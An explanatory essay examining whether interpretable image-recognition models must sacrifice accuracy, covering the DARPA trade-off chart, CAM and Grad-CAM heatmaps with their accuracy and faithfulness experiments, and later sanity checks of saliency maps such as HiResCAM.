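# Do vision models have to give up accuracy to be interpretable?

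## What the trade-off claim says and what would test it

An image-recognition model takes in pixels and returns a label, such as a bird species or a diagnosis. The most accurate models are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, called weights, and reading the weights does not tell anyone why a particular picture got its label. Many researchers think that a model simple enough for a person to follow will make more mistakes than one that nobody can follow. Others think that good design can make a model understandable with little or no loss of accuracy. Still others think that no accuracy has to be given up, because a separate tool can explain the opaque model afterwards.

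Anyone choosing a model needs to know which of these views is right. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a medical network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which marked the type of X-ray machine and was unrelated to what was wrong with the patient. A network like that can do well on test images and then lose much of its accuracy when a hospital buys new equipment. If a model whose reasoning radiologists can check is a tenth of a percentage point less accurate, the hospital should probably take it. If it is ten points less accurate, the hospital would reduce the risk of hidden faults but would certainly make more wrong diagnoses.

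### Networks, scores and datasets

A convolutional network slides small filters, each a grid of weights, across the image. At every position a filter produces one number, which is high where the local pattern matches the weights, and the resulting grid of numbers is a feature map. Later layers apply new filters to the feature maps of earlier ones and so respond to larger and more complicated patterns. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with about 25 million weights, ends with 2,048 feature maps, each 7 by 7 numbers for an image of the usual size. The network averages each map down to a single number and then computes, for every class $c$,

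$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\bar{A}_k$$

where $\bar{A}_k$ is the average of the $k$-th feature map, $w_{c,k}$ is the weight that links this map to the class, and $b_c$ is a constant. The result $s_c$ is the class score. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers (a vector). It then passes the vectors through layers that update each one with a weighted mix of all the others. It also ends by computing a score for each class. In both designs, the part before the final classification step, which turns the image into features, is called the backbone. Developers usually take a backbone already trained on a large collection of images and place their own classifier on top.

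Two datasets, ImageNet and CUB-200, come up often in this debate. Standard ImageNet has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to musical instruments, with about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 for validation. CUB-200 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with roughly half of the photographs used for testing. Its annotators drew a box around each bird, marked its parts and noted attributes such as wing colour. CUB-200 is popular for work on interpretable models because bird species often differ in small visible details that a person can name. The usual measure on both datasets is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is correct.

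### What "interpretable" can mean

Interpretability is harder to define than accuracy. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without explaining what they meant. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a later survey of brain-imaging work, reports that the field still had no formal definition. Lipton distinguished transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, and he identified three versions of transparency.

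The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person given the input and the weights can work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. ResNet-50 performs roughly 4 billion multiplications for one image, so at one per second a person would need more than a century. A short decision tree (a flowchart of yes/no questions) passes easily, but one with thousands of branches fails, which is why Lipton denies that any family of models is inherently interpretable.

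Decomposability is a weaker demand that each input, weight and calculation have its own intuitive meaning. Contrary to a common assumption, linear models, which add up weighted inputs, don't always meet it. Lipton argues that they often need heavily engineered inputs to match deep networks, and that a weight on an input nobody understands explains very little. In the formula above, for example, the last step of ResNet-50 is a linear model, but the network remains opaque because nobody has said what each $\bar{A}_k$ stands for.

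Lipton's third version, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it will converge to a unique solution. Deep learning lacks such a proof, but this matters less to someone who wants to understand a trained network.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction, produced by a separate procedure after training without changing the model. It may be a sentence, a set of similar training examples, or a heatmap, which is an image overlay marking the regions a method scores as important. In the *Communications of the ACM* version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton writes that the appeal of such explanations is that one can interpret opaque models "after the fact, without sacrificing predictive performance". He also warns that people who optimise them to satisfy an audience may produce explanations that are plausible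 but wrong.

Rudin's preferred alternative is the inherently interpretable model, one that its designers constrain in form so that its own computation serves as the explanation. Its explanations then have faithfulness, meaning that they match what the model actually computes. She contrasts it with the black-box model, whose computation is too complicated for a person to follow even with full access to it. (Rudin also applies "black box" to models that a company keeps secret. That is a separate problem, since publication cures secrecy and does nothing about complexity.)

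Rudin says that how much a model must be constrained to be interpretable depends on the domain, and she allows for a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. This latitude matters a lot in vision. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, discuss networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples, and point out that these are still deep networks. Calling them interpretable means that they reason in a way a specialist recognises, not that they are simple. They would fail Lipton's simulatability test by a wide margin. So a report that an interpretable vision model lost no accuracy is informative only if we also know which part of the model's computation a person can follow.

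### The DARPA chart

The best-known picture of the trade-off comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which in August 2016 was seeking teams for a new programme on explainable AI. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, his slides for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) placed the main families of machine-learning methods on a chart of prediction accuracy against explainability. In the formal call for proposals, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), the agency described "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning often the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees more explainable but less accurate.

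Rudin objects that no data produced this figure and that neither axis has units. It is also unclear which algorithms it compares, though a reader would naturally assume that someone had run several on one dataset. She asks whether it would be fair to compare CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. Anyone can also manufacture a trade-off by removing parts from a complex model until its accuracy falls.

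DARPA in a sense conceded the point about data in advance, because Gunning's slides carry the label "notional". Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, again called the chart notional and softened the wording to say that there *seems* to be a tension. The programme existed to find more explainable methods that kept accuracy high, so the agency did not treat the tension as unavoidable.

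The idea spread more widely than the caveat. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a large survey, stated flatly that a model's performance trades off against its transparency, but added that understanding a system can help its builders correct it. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, drew a similar chart but limited it to complex problems in the caption, noting that simple models are competitive on simpler ones.

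Image recognition is a complex problem, so someone choosing a vision model can take no reassurance from that caption. But the chart gives them little guidance. Hardly anyone would propose a decision tree over raw pixels as a serious alternative to a deep network on ImageNet. The realistic choice is between deep networks with and without constraints, and the chart shows both as a single dot.

### Three claims under one name

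People who speak of "the trade-off" may have any of three claims in mind, and evidence for one can be worthless for another.

The first claim, the constraint claim, is that requiring a model to be interpretable lowers its accuracy. Mumuni and Mumuni put it cautiously, writing that methods that build in explanations during training may impose constraints that harm accuracy. The claim is about cause and effect, so the way to test it is to train two models that differ only in the constraint and compare their accuracy. Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that interpretability must reduce accuracy. They also note that the best evidence against the claim comes from tables of data with meaningful columns, such as a defendant's age and number of past crimes. Rudin calls the general trade-off a myth and extends that view to vision, but evidence from tables can't settle the question for vision, because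 individual pixels don't carry meaning the way those columns do.

The trend claim, which the DARPA chart depicts, is that among the models people have built, the more accurate ones are harder to understand. This trend could hold even if constraints didn't reduce accuracy. Rudin says that belief in the trade-off has led many researchers to give up on interpretable models before trying. If so, the most accurate models would be opaque simply because their builders never tried to make them interpretable. Conversely, a constraint might reduce accuracy by five points while unconstrained networks show no trend, because the weak and strong ones are all equally opaque.

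Testing the trend claim requires measuring the chart's other axis. Gunning and Aha held that this takes experiments with people, and the DARPA programme planned to measure users' satisfaction, understanding of the system, task performance and whether they trusted the system appropriately. The planned experiments compared users who got full explanations with users who got partial ones or none, and with users of a state-of-the-art system without explanations. These measures can disagree. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, described by Grote and Buchholz, people could follow a simple model's predictions better than a complex one's, but they made no better decisions and failed to correct the model's mistakes. Grote and Buchholz warn against reading too much into such studies, since the participants are typically not experts, have no proper incentives and have never used the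 model before. Their warning seems right, but it leaves too few good measurements to test the trend claim.

The last claim, the add-on claim, is that post-hoc explanations remove the need to choose between accuracy and interpretability. The Grad-CAM paper takes this position for its method, which uses heatmaps to explain a network without changing it. If the add-on claim holds, the constraint claim may be true and still not matter. Accuracy figures cannot test the add-on claim, because a post-hoc method does not change the model's accuracy. Testing it requires evidence on whether the explanations are faithful to the model and whether they help people understand it.

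Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must fall short, because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would *be* the black box, and one could throw the original away. The argument works best against explanations that are small predictive models meant to imitate a large one. A heatmap is not meant to reproduce the network's predictions, so the worry about heatmaps is more that they leave out too much. A heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but not what the network did with them. How serious that omission is depends on what the person wanted to know.

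### What makes a comparison fair

We can test the constraint claim by measuring the accuracy gap, which is the accuracy of the best black-box model minus that of the best interpretable one in a matched comparison. In a matched comparison, both models have the same backbone, pretraining, data and image cropping. A gap of zero means that the constraint did not reduce accuracy, and a negative gap means that the interpretable model was more accurate.

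An invented example shows what goes wrong without the matching. Suppose that researchers build two bird classifiers, one black-box and one interpretable, on each of two backbones, with these top-1 accuracies:

| | Older backbone | Newer backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box classifier | 80% | 89% |
| Interpretable classifier | 77% | 86% |

The black box scores 80% on the older backbone and 89% on the newer one, and the interpretable model scores 77% and 86%, a 3-point gap on either backbone. A team that compares its interpretable model on the newer backbone with an older published black-box result would conclude that interpretability improved accuracy by 6 points. A sceptic who compares the newest black box with an old interpretable model would find a loss of 12 points. Both comparisons mostly measure the difference between the backbones. Even if a third team uses the newer backbone for both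 models, the interpretable model will appear to win by a point if the team tunes its black box carelessly and it reaches only 85%.

The other conditions guard against the same kind of error. If only one team crops every photograph to the box around the bird, its model has less distracting background to deal with. A backbone pretrained on wildlife photographs has an advantage over one pretrained on general images. Some interpretable models also train on additional labels, such as the wing colour of each bird, and a strict comparison would make these labels available for training the black box too. Effort is harder to equalise. Rudin admits that interpretable models can take considerable computation and expertise to build, so a poor result may reflect too little effort.

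Small accuracy gaps call for caution even when the models are otherwise matched. Treating CUB-200's 5,794 test images as a random sample gives a model with 80% accuracy a standard error of about half a point, compared with about 0.2 points for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Two models tested on the same images tend to get many of the same ones right or wrong, so the difference between their accuracies is often less noisy than these figures suggest. Still, a gap of a few tenths of a point on CUB-200, from one training run of each model, is weak evidence for or against a trade-off.

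Rudin's more basic objection to comparisons of this kind is that they hold the data fixed. In practice, people look at what a model is doing, find mistakes in the data and train again. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. A matched comparison would miss those improvements. Her example involves cable records and trouble tickets, though, so vision researchers would have to show separately that people can repair an image dataset in the same way by inspecting an interpretable network.

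## Grad-CAM and the claim that a heatmap costs no accuracy

The clearest statement of the add-on claim in vision is in the work on Grad-CAM, which extends an older heatmap method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM). CAM users often had to rebuild the network and accept a loss of accuracy.

### Class Activation Mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, built CAM on global average pooling, the averaging step near the end of ResNet-50. Both this step and the weighted sum that follows it are linear, so the network could equally well apply the class weights first and average afterwards. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the number at position $(i,j)$ of the $k$-th map and $Z$ for the number of positions. Leaving out the constant $b_c$, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero because it hardly affected accuracy, the class score is

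$$s_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_{c,k}\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The bracket on the right gives one number for each position. These numbers form the class activation map, and their average is exactly the class score. Stretching the map to the size of the photograph gives a heatmap. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the rounded top and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

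CAM therefore describes the network's last step exactly. If one position has twice the value of another, it contributes twice as much to the score. But CAM doesn't explain the dozens of layers that produced the feature maps. The location is also less precise than it looks, because each number in a late feature map depends on a large area of the image as well as the pixels directly beneath it.

The rearrangement works only if the network goes straight from the averages to a weighted sum. VGG-16, a popular convolutional network of the time, instead passes its last feature maps through fully connected layers, where every output depends on every position of every map, so no map has a single weight. To use CAM, Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with a new convolutional layer with 1,024 feature maps, global average pooling and a new classification layer, then trained the result on ImageNet.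 They made similar changes to two other convolutional networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" reports that rebuilding the networks to produce heatmaps lowers accuracy by 1–2% in most cases. That fits its top-5 results better than its top-1 results. Top-5 scoring counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring ones. Top-1 error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to the rebuilt AlexNet reduced its top-1 error to 44.9%.

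The GoogLeNet figure is a little misleading as a measure of the accuracy lost to CAM. GoogLeNet already used global average pooling, so Zhou and colleagues could have drawn the maps without changing the network. The 3.1-point loss came from removing several layers to enlarge the last feature maps from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, which gives a finer heatmap.

### From class weights to gradients

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to weight each feature map without rebuilding the network. It uses the gradient $\partial s_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$, which measures how fast the class score would change if one number in a feature map rose slightly while the others stayed the same. Standard software computes gradients quickly because training a neural network already requires them.

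Grad-CAM first runs the image through the network and takes the score of the chosen class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. It then computes the gradient of that score for every number in the last convolutional layer and averages the gradients over each feature map:

$$\alpha_{c,k} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

This average is the weight of the map. Finally, the method multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

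$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\,A^k\Big)$$

On a network built for CAM, Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap as CAM apart from the ReLU. Raising $A^k_{ij}$ by one unit raises the average of that map by $1/Z$, and so raises the class score by $w_{c,k}/Z$. This gradient is the same at every position, so averaging it gives $\alpha_{c,k} = w_{c,k}/Z$. The factor $1/Z$ is the same for all maps and disappears when the heatmap is rescaled for display.

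On VGG-16 the gradients differ from one position to the next, and the weights become approximations. Selvaraju and colleagues describe them as a partial linearisation of the later layers, which treats a curved function as if it were straight near the current image. Averaging the gradients also discards information about position. Suppose raising a feature map's values on the left of the image would increase the class score, and raising them on the right would decrease it by the same amount. The average gradient is then zero, so the map drops out of the heatmap even though the prediction depends heavily on it. The numbers in a Grad-CAM map add up to the class score on CAM's architecture but in general don't on VGG-16, so Grad-CAM gives up some exactness to work on a wider range of networks.

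Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) describe another effect of averaging in *Grad-CAM++*. They imagine three feature maps of 80 positions each, which detect parts of an object at 15, 4 and 2 positions. The gradient is 1 where a map is active and 0 elsewhere, so averaging gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest part then appears about an eighth as bright as the largest, although each active position matters equally to the score. They argue that this is why Grad-CAM often misses some of the dogs in a picture of several, or highlights only part of a snake. Grad-CAM++ instead gives each position its own weight.

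The ReLU removes information too. Take two feature maps of 2 by 2 positions:

$$A^1=\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\quad \alpha_1=0.5,\qquad A^2=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{bmatrix},\quad \alpha_2=-0.25$$

The weighted sum is

$$0.5\,A^1-0.25\,A^2=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

and after ReLU only the 1 in the top left corner remains. The evidence against the class, in the bottom right corner, has gone. If these maps came from a network with global average pooling and no constant, the four numbers before ReLU would add up to the class score, which is zero. Someone looking at the heatmap would see one bright corner and no sign that the rest of the image cancelled it.

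Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU because they want to show only what supports the class, and they think positions with negative values probably belong to other objects. Without the ReLU, their error at locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. They also reverse the sign of the gradients to make a separate map of the regions whose removal would make the network more confident. A user can recover some of what the ReLU discarded by looking at both maps, but the usual Grad-CAM heatmap shows only the positive values.

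### The accuracy figures

Selvaraju and colleagues begin from the premise that accuracy typically trades off against simplicity or interpretability, and they present CAM as an instance. Grad-CAM, they write, makes existing networks interpretable without altering their architecture, "thus avoiding the interpretability vs. accuracy trade-off". These are their top-1 results on ImageNet's validation images, with GoogLeNet in its original form in both rows:

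| Network and heatmap method | Classification error | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-16 with Grad-CAM | 30.38% | 56.51% |
| Rebuilt VGG-16 with CAM | 33.40% | 57.20% |
| GoogLeNet with Grad-CAM | 31.9% | 60.09% |
| GoogLeNet with CAM | 31.9% | 60.09% |

The Grad-CAM paper measures localisation error by keeping the part of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drawing a box around the largest connected region. A prediction counts as correct only if the class is right and the box matches the annotator's box closely enough.

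Rebuilding VGG-16 for CAM lowered its accuracy by 3 points by these figures, or by 2.2 points using the error that Zhou and colleagues measured for the original network. Both numbers combine the effect of making the network explainable with any effect of making it much smaller, because the rebuild removes the fully connected layers, which hold most of VGG-16's roughly 138 million weights.

CAM and Grad-CAM give identical results in the GoogLeNet rows because GoogLeNet, like ResNet-50, already has the architecture that CAM needs. CAM doesn't reduce accuracy on such networks either, so Grad-CAM has no trade-off to avoid. Grad-CAM does have an advantage over CAM for networks like VGG-16 and for systems that do more than classify.

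The difference in localisation is also weaker evidence than it looks. A network must get the class right to score on this test, so the more accurate classifier has an advantage. Among the images that each version of VGG-16 classified correctly, the box was right about 62% of the time with Grad-CAM and 64% with CAM. CAM also had the lower top-5 localisation error, at 45.14% against 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

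In a short companion abstract, also titled *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) stated the trade-off and cited CAM as an example of it, but did not claim to avoid it. The full paper did make that claim. The longer version of *Grad-CAM*, published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in October 2019, repeats the claim word for word, although Selvaraju and colleagues had by then added the GoogLeNet rows.

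Grad-CAM does not reduce a network's accuracy, because it is a post-hoc method and leaves every prediction unchanged. The same would be true of a method that ignored the network and highlighted the centre of every photograph. Grad-CAM's value for interpretability therefore depends on how much its heatmaps help people understand the network, and Selvaraju and colleagues ran experiments on this.

### Experiments on understanding and faithfulness

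Most of the experiments with people used Guided Grad-CAM, a more detailed variant. It multiplies the coarse heatmap, pixel by pixel, with the output of guided backpropagation, an older method that traces positive influences on the score back to individual pixels. Guided backpropagation adds the fine detail that Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 map for VGG-16 lacks, while Grad-CAM separates the classes, for which guided backpropagation alone gives nearly identical pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that the coarse map can locate a cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat", whereas the combined picture highlights the cat's stripes.

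In the first study, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs that each contained objects of exactly two categories and made pictures explaining one of the two categories. They showed the pictures, without the original photographs, to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them which category each picture showed. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone.

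The improvement of almost 17 points is large, but guessing between two options would give 50%. Guided backpropagation scored below that, and Guided Grad-CAM scored 11 points above it. The task is also a limited test of whether people understand the network. A worker who recognises a dog in the picture has learned which object the highlighted pixels belong to, but may still have no idea why the network called it a dog.

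The second study tested whether explanations help people tell a better network from a worse one. Selvaraju and colleagues compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, which scored about 10 points lower on the dataset they used. They chose only images that both networks had classified correctly, so that workers could not tell the networks apart by their predictions. The 54 workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

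People preferred the better network on the basis of its explanations, but they already did so with the older method, and the new one added 0.27 on a scale four points wide. Because the study compared only one pair of networks, it is hard to know what the workers responded to. VGG-16's pictures may simply look cleaner. Every prediction was right, so the study also didn't test whether an explanation helps someone notice that a particular prediction is wrong, which would be the more useful skill for a radiologist.

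To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of each image in turn and recorded how much the class score changed. They then ranked the patches by this change and by heatmap intensity, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Over 2,510 images, the correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation and 0.208 for CAM.

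Grad-CAM is more faithful than earlier methods on this measure, as the paper concludes, but a correlation of 0.254 is low. If masking is a good guide to what matters to the network, the heatmap often ranks regions quite differently from their actual effect. Masking is an imperfect test, though, because a photograph with a blank square is unlike anything in the training data. CAM also scores low, even though it describes the last step of its own network exactly. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the test, and some from the imprecise match between positions in a feature map and patches of pixels.

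The most practical result concerns bias in training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The model did well on validation images but reached only 82% accuracy on a test set balanced by gender. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same and retrained. Accuracy rose to 90%, and the maps now highlighted things like white coats and stethoscopes.

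This is the kind of repair that Rudin describes in her work on the electrical grid, but here the team made it with a black box and a post-hoc explanation. The 8 points gained are more than CAM lost on VGG-16. It is uncertain how much the heatmaps contributed, because the study had no comparison group. The model was mislabelling female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and someone looking through its mistakes without heatmaps might have found the problem as quickly. The heatmaps marked only faces and hair, and the researchers had to infer that gender was the cause. Selvaraju and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, which seems about right.

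### Captions and questions

Grad-CAM can use any number that depends smoothly on the feature maps, not just a class score. For a captioning system, it can be the log probability that the system assigns to a caption. For visual question answering, where a system answers a question about an image, it can be the score of one possible answer. Selvaraju and colleagues say that CAM cannot handle these tasks, though Zhou and colleagues had already drawn CAM maps for a simple question-answering system.

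In one example from Selvaraju and colleagues, a captioning system mentioned a man and a pizza, and the heatmap covered both but not a nearby woman, whom the caption didn't mention. To measure this more systematically, they used another program to caption particular regions of images, then made Grad-CAM maps for those captions with a system that captions whole images. On average, the maps were 3.27 times as bright inside the region as outside it, compared with a ratio of 1 for a uniform map.

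The results were much weaker for single words. Over 1,000 images, the brightest point of the map fell on the object the word named only 30.0% of the time. This figure doesn't show whether the map is wrong, because a captioning system may produce "bench" based on the preceding words or the park in the background, and then a faithful map should miss the bench.

The question-answering examples raise the same difficulty. One system, asked the colour of a fire hydrant, answered "red", and the map highlighted the hydrant's red lower part. The map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap. Another system correctly answered that a person was hitting a tennis ball, but the map did not highlight the ball. The researchers concluded that the system was answering from context and noted that such a system might be risky to use. Their inference is useful only if the map is faithful. On this task, Grad-CAM's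 correlation with masking was 0.60, much higher than for classification, and guided backpropagation's was 0.42.

They also compared the maps with records of where people looked when answering the same kind of question. Over 1,374 pairs of images and questions, the correlation was 0.136. This doesn't measure how faithful Grad-CAM's maps are to the system, because even a perfectly faithful map would agree poorly with human attention if the system used different parts of the image from those people use.

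### What the heatmap leaves out

A map that localises objects better is not necessarily more faithful to the classifier's decision either. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that overlap with an annotator's box may have little to do with what drove the decision. Yet they also criticise Grad-CAM for highlighting only part of an object. If a classifier recognises a bird from its head alone, as it often can, a map that covers the whole body is less faithful.

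Heatmaps can help find objects even if they explain little. Zhou and colleagues used CAM to crop the CUB-200 photographs around each bird, which raised accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%. Using the annotators' boxes instead gave 70.5%. Cropping this way doesn't require knowing why the network picked the species.

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, only about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still covered the dog, and the map for "tiger cat" still covered the cat. They present this as robustness, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know what went wrong. The map for "airliner" seemed to highlight the background, which hardly explains such a confident mistake, and the map for "boxer" looked normal even though the network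 gave that class almost no probability. Grad-CAM explains the score of one class without comparing it with the others, and the display then rescales the map, so weak evidence can look as bright as strong evidence.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried to add words to the heatmaps. They took the feature maps with the largest weights and named each one after the labelled objects it tended to respond to. For a picture of a bookshop, the names included "book" and "shelf". This gets closer to explaining what the network detected, but the names are loose, since a feature map could be given a name with an overlap of only 5% between its active area and the labelled object.

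The Grad-CAM paper also describes a trade-off between interpretability and faithfulness. It says that a more faithful explanation of a model is typically harder to interpret, and that one could argue a fully faithful explanation would be the entire model. This is close to Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanations, but Grad-CAM is still meant to give a post-hoc explanation that is readable and faithful near one image. A Grad-CAM map for VGG-16 summarises the effect of 138 million weights on one prediction in 196 numbers. Making the map doesn't change the model's accuracy, but the map is less faithful to the model because it leaves so much out.

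Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the fault one is looking for. Rudin's X-ray network relied on the word "portable", and a heatmap that highlighted the lettering would expose the problem, because no diagnosis should depend on that part of the film. If the network instead relied on a meaningless texture in the right part of the lung, the heatmap would highlight the region a doctor expected and would not reveal the fault. Even detecting the lettering problem requires the heatmap to reflect what the network computes. Later researchers tested that assumption more strictly than by checking the heatmap's correlation with masked patches.

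## Tests of whether heatmaps explain the model

### Randomising the network

An edge detector is a simple program that traces the outlines in a photograph without training data or a neural network. Its output still often looks like a heatmap, because most people would expect a bird classifier's heatmap to highlight the outline of the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this resemblance to argue that judging heatmaps by eye is unreliable. They instead destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its heatmaps changed.

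In the main test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, until no trained weights remained. After each step they drew a new heatmap for the same image and measured how similar it was to the original heatmap. They tested Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

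"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also trained a network on shuffled labels until it matched more than 95% of them, which it could do only by memorising the images. The paper then compared this network's heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the heatmaps could not be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

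Plain gradient maps, which score each pixel by how sensitive the class score is to it, changed substantially in both tests, as did Grad-CAM's maps. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's maps by those from guided backpropagation to add fine detail, also failed. This weakens some of the evidence for Grad-CAM, because most of the original experiments with people used the guided version. Grad-CAM alone can locate a tiger cat, but the stripes in the guided map come from guided backpropagation, which would probably have produced much the same stripes from a network with random weights.

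Grad-CAM passed, but not clearly on every measure. On Inception v3, its maps were among those that changed least, along with the maps from the two guided methods, when measured by structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness in two pictures.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) suspected that guided backpropagation had failed because of the test images. An image of a handwritten digit contains one object on a blank background. Even an untrained network responds mainly to the digit, and a correct map for a trained network should also highlight it, so similar maps from the two networks prove little about the method.

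To separate the two explanations, they designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that an untrained one responds to. In one task, each image combined two small ImageNet photographs, and only one of them determined the label. When an espresso determined the label and a baboon was the other photograph, guided backpropagation highlighted both for an untrained network, but only the espresso for a network that had learned the task.

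Guided backpropagation therefore does depend on the weights, at least sometimes. But the evidence consists of example pictures and covers only this method and plain gradients. And if a working network and a random one give the same map for an ordinary photograph of one animal, no one can use that map to tell whether the network works.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a flaw in the scoring. For the same patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, structural similarity includes the factor

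$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that ignored the network and drew noise would therefore seem to respond strongly to randomisation. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of why they score so well. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the patches that each method ranked highest and recorded how far the prediction fell, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients.

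Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap shouldn't always change much when layers are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, randomising the later layers can't make the network use it. ResNets also have shortcuts that copy a layer's input past the layer, so that input survives when the layer is randomised. When they randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still strongly correlated, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar too.

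They accept that a change in the model should change its explanation, but conclude that the test can only give a yes or no and can't rank the methods that pass. That seems right, so Grad-CAM's result is modest. Its maps depend on the weights, but they could still highlight the wrong places.

### Places the network did not use

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace one such error to the step in which Grad-CAM averages the gradients. Averaging can make an important feature map disappear from the heatmap, and it can also highlight a position that counted against the class. Suppose a network passes its last feature maps straight to a weighted sum, without pooling, so that every position has its own weight. Here is an invented case with one feature map and its gradients:

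$$A=\begin{bmatrix}3&3\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A}=\begin{bmatrix}3&-1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

With no constant term, the class score is $3\times3-1\times3=6$. The top left position adds 9 and the top right subtracts 3. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to 0.5 and multiplies the whole map by that average, so both top positions get 1.5 and look equally important.

HiResCAM, the replacement that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each position by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

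$$H_{c,ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

In the example, this gives 9 and −3, which add up to the class score. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact in this sense for any convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer.

The flaw affects fewer networks than the title of Draelos and Carin's paper suggests. On networks with global average pooling, such as ResNet-50, HiResCAM gives the same result as Grad-CAM and CAM. To make the methods differ, Draelos and Carin had to use versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling. On VGG-16, which ends in several fully connected layers, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee. Where the guarantee does hold, it applies to positions in the last feature maps, not pixels of the photograph.

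On PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object, Draelos and Carin measured the distance between each map and the network's exact contributions. For the modified ResNet-34, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero by construction. The maps therefore differ, but the distances have no natural scale and don't measure how often a person would draw a wrong conclusion.

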